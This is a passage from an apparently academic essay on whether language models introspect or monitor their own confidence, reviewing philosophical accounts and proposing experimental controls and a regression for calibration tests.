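Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense. Everything a language model does uses its activations, so it reads information from its own internal state even when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Strong introspection requires a second-order process, a computation that takes another computation in the same system as its input. Behaviour can't establish that a model has such a process, because a single process could produce both the answer and the confidence rating.

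The evidence they ask for resembles the brain experiments on monkeys. If disrupting part of a model stopped its confidence from following its accuracy, without changing the accuracy itself, researchers would have a reason to think that separate processes produced the two. The experiments that altered activations in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* are a step toward such evidence, but they don't show that the confidence signal comes from a process that monitors another one.

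Singh and colleagues also describe work by Macar and colleagues (2026), who studied the internal mechanism behind reports of injected thoughts in Gemma 3 27B and found a network of components that detects anomalies. Adding a learned vector to the activations increased reports of injected concepts by about 75% but left detection largely unchanged. The model's reports therefore depended heavily on how readily it reported an anomaly, as well as on whether it had detected one. Stated confidence might work similarly, in which case training could make a model sound more or less sure without changing what it detects about its answers.

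A weaker, functional account of introspection doesn't require such a second-order process. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, calls it the "lightweight account" and traces it to several philosophers and AI researchers. By Kammerer and Frankish's definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did something similar. According to Scientific American, it calculated a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer.

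Zakharova rejects this account for three reasons. She argues that language models lack a persisting subject that could introspect. She also argues that a person can't mistake someone else's mental state for their own when introspecting, whereas a language model relies on information that could just as well support a judgement about another system. Finally, she thinks the definition is too broad, because many systems that plainly don't introspect also regulate themselves.

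A calibration test can't show whether a model is a persisting subject. It can address the second objection, and Moran and Whiting's results support Zakharova on that objection, since one model's confidence matched another model's performance about as well as it matched its own. The third objection matters less for self-monitoring, which requires only that a model assess its own likely success.

On the functional account, confidence based on output consistency would count as self-monitoring. So would a rating based on the model's own attempt, if the model used that rating to decide what to do. A rating based only on the number of brackets would not, because it represents the puzzle and not the model. Reading difficulty from the question is therefore the most damaging of the three rival explanations, and a test should rule it out first.

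### Controls for the test

Four controls would separate most of these explanations:

| Control | Result that favours self-monitoring |
|---|---|
| Question-only predictor | The model's confidence predicts its success better than the question does |
| Another model's confidence | Each model's confidence predicts its own success better than the other model's |
| Matched difficulty | Confidence is higher on right answers among equally hard problems |
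| No reasoning | Confidence remains informative when the model can't work through the problem |

The question-only predictor should be as good as the tester can make it. Moran and Whiting's 19 features are too crude to rule out much. A better choice is a second language model trained on pilot puzzles, each labeled with whether the tested model solved it. As with a probe, the tester should train it on some of the invented rule systems and test it on the others.

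The second control needs two models with similar accuracy on the same puzzles. The tester calculates the AUROC of model A's confidence twice, once against A's results and once against B's. Values of 0.78 and 0.77 would suggest that A's confidence reflects how hard the puzzles are in general, while 0.78 and 0.62 would suggest that it reflects something specific to A. Puzzles that only one of the models solves are especially useful, because general difficulty can't explain why each model is more confident on the puzzles that it alone solves.

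A regression can combine the first two controls:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*Q* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*M* + *b*<sub>3</sub>*C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is right, *Q* is the question-only prediction, *M* is the other model's confidence and *C* is the model's own confidence. If *b*<sub>3</sub> is clearly above zero, the model's confidence adds information that the other two lack. With a *b*<sub>3</sub> of 2, for example, if the model's confidence on a puzzle rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, the predicted chance of success would rise from 50% to about 55%.

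The strictest way to control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. The model's written working still differs between attempts, so a second model should also rate the attempts from that working, after the tester removes any sentences in which the first model comments on its own confidence.

In the no-reasoning condition, the tester turns off extended reasoning and allows only an answer and a confidence number. The puzzles will need to be easier, because accuracy will fall. The tester should also check the replies for inline solving, although with some commercial models it may be impossible to rule out hidden reasoning. If confidence is informative only when the model reasons, the model may still be monitoring its attempt, but the tester can't distinguish this from ordinary checking of the written work. If confidence remains informative without reasoning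 and also passes the other three controls, the main rival explanation left is output consistency, which the tester can test by comparing firm errors with reliable successes.
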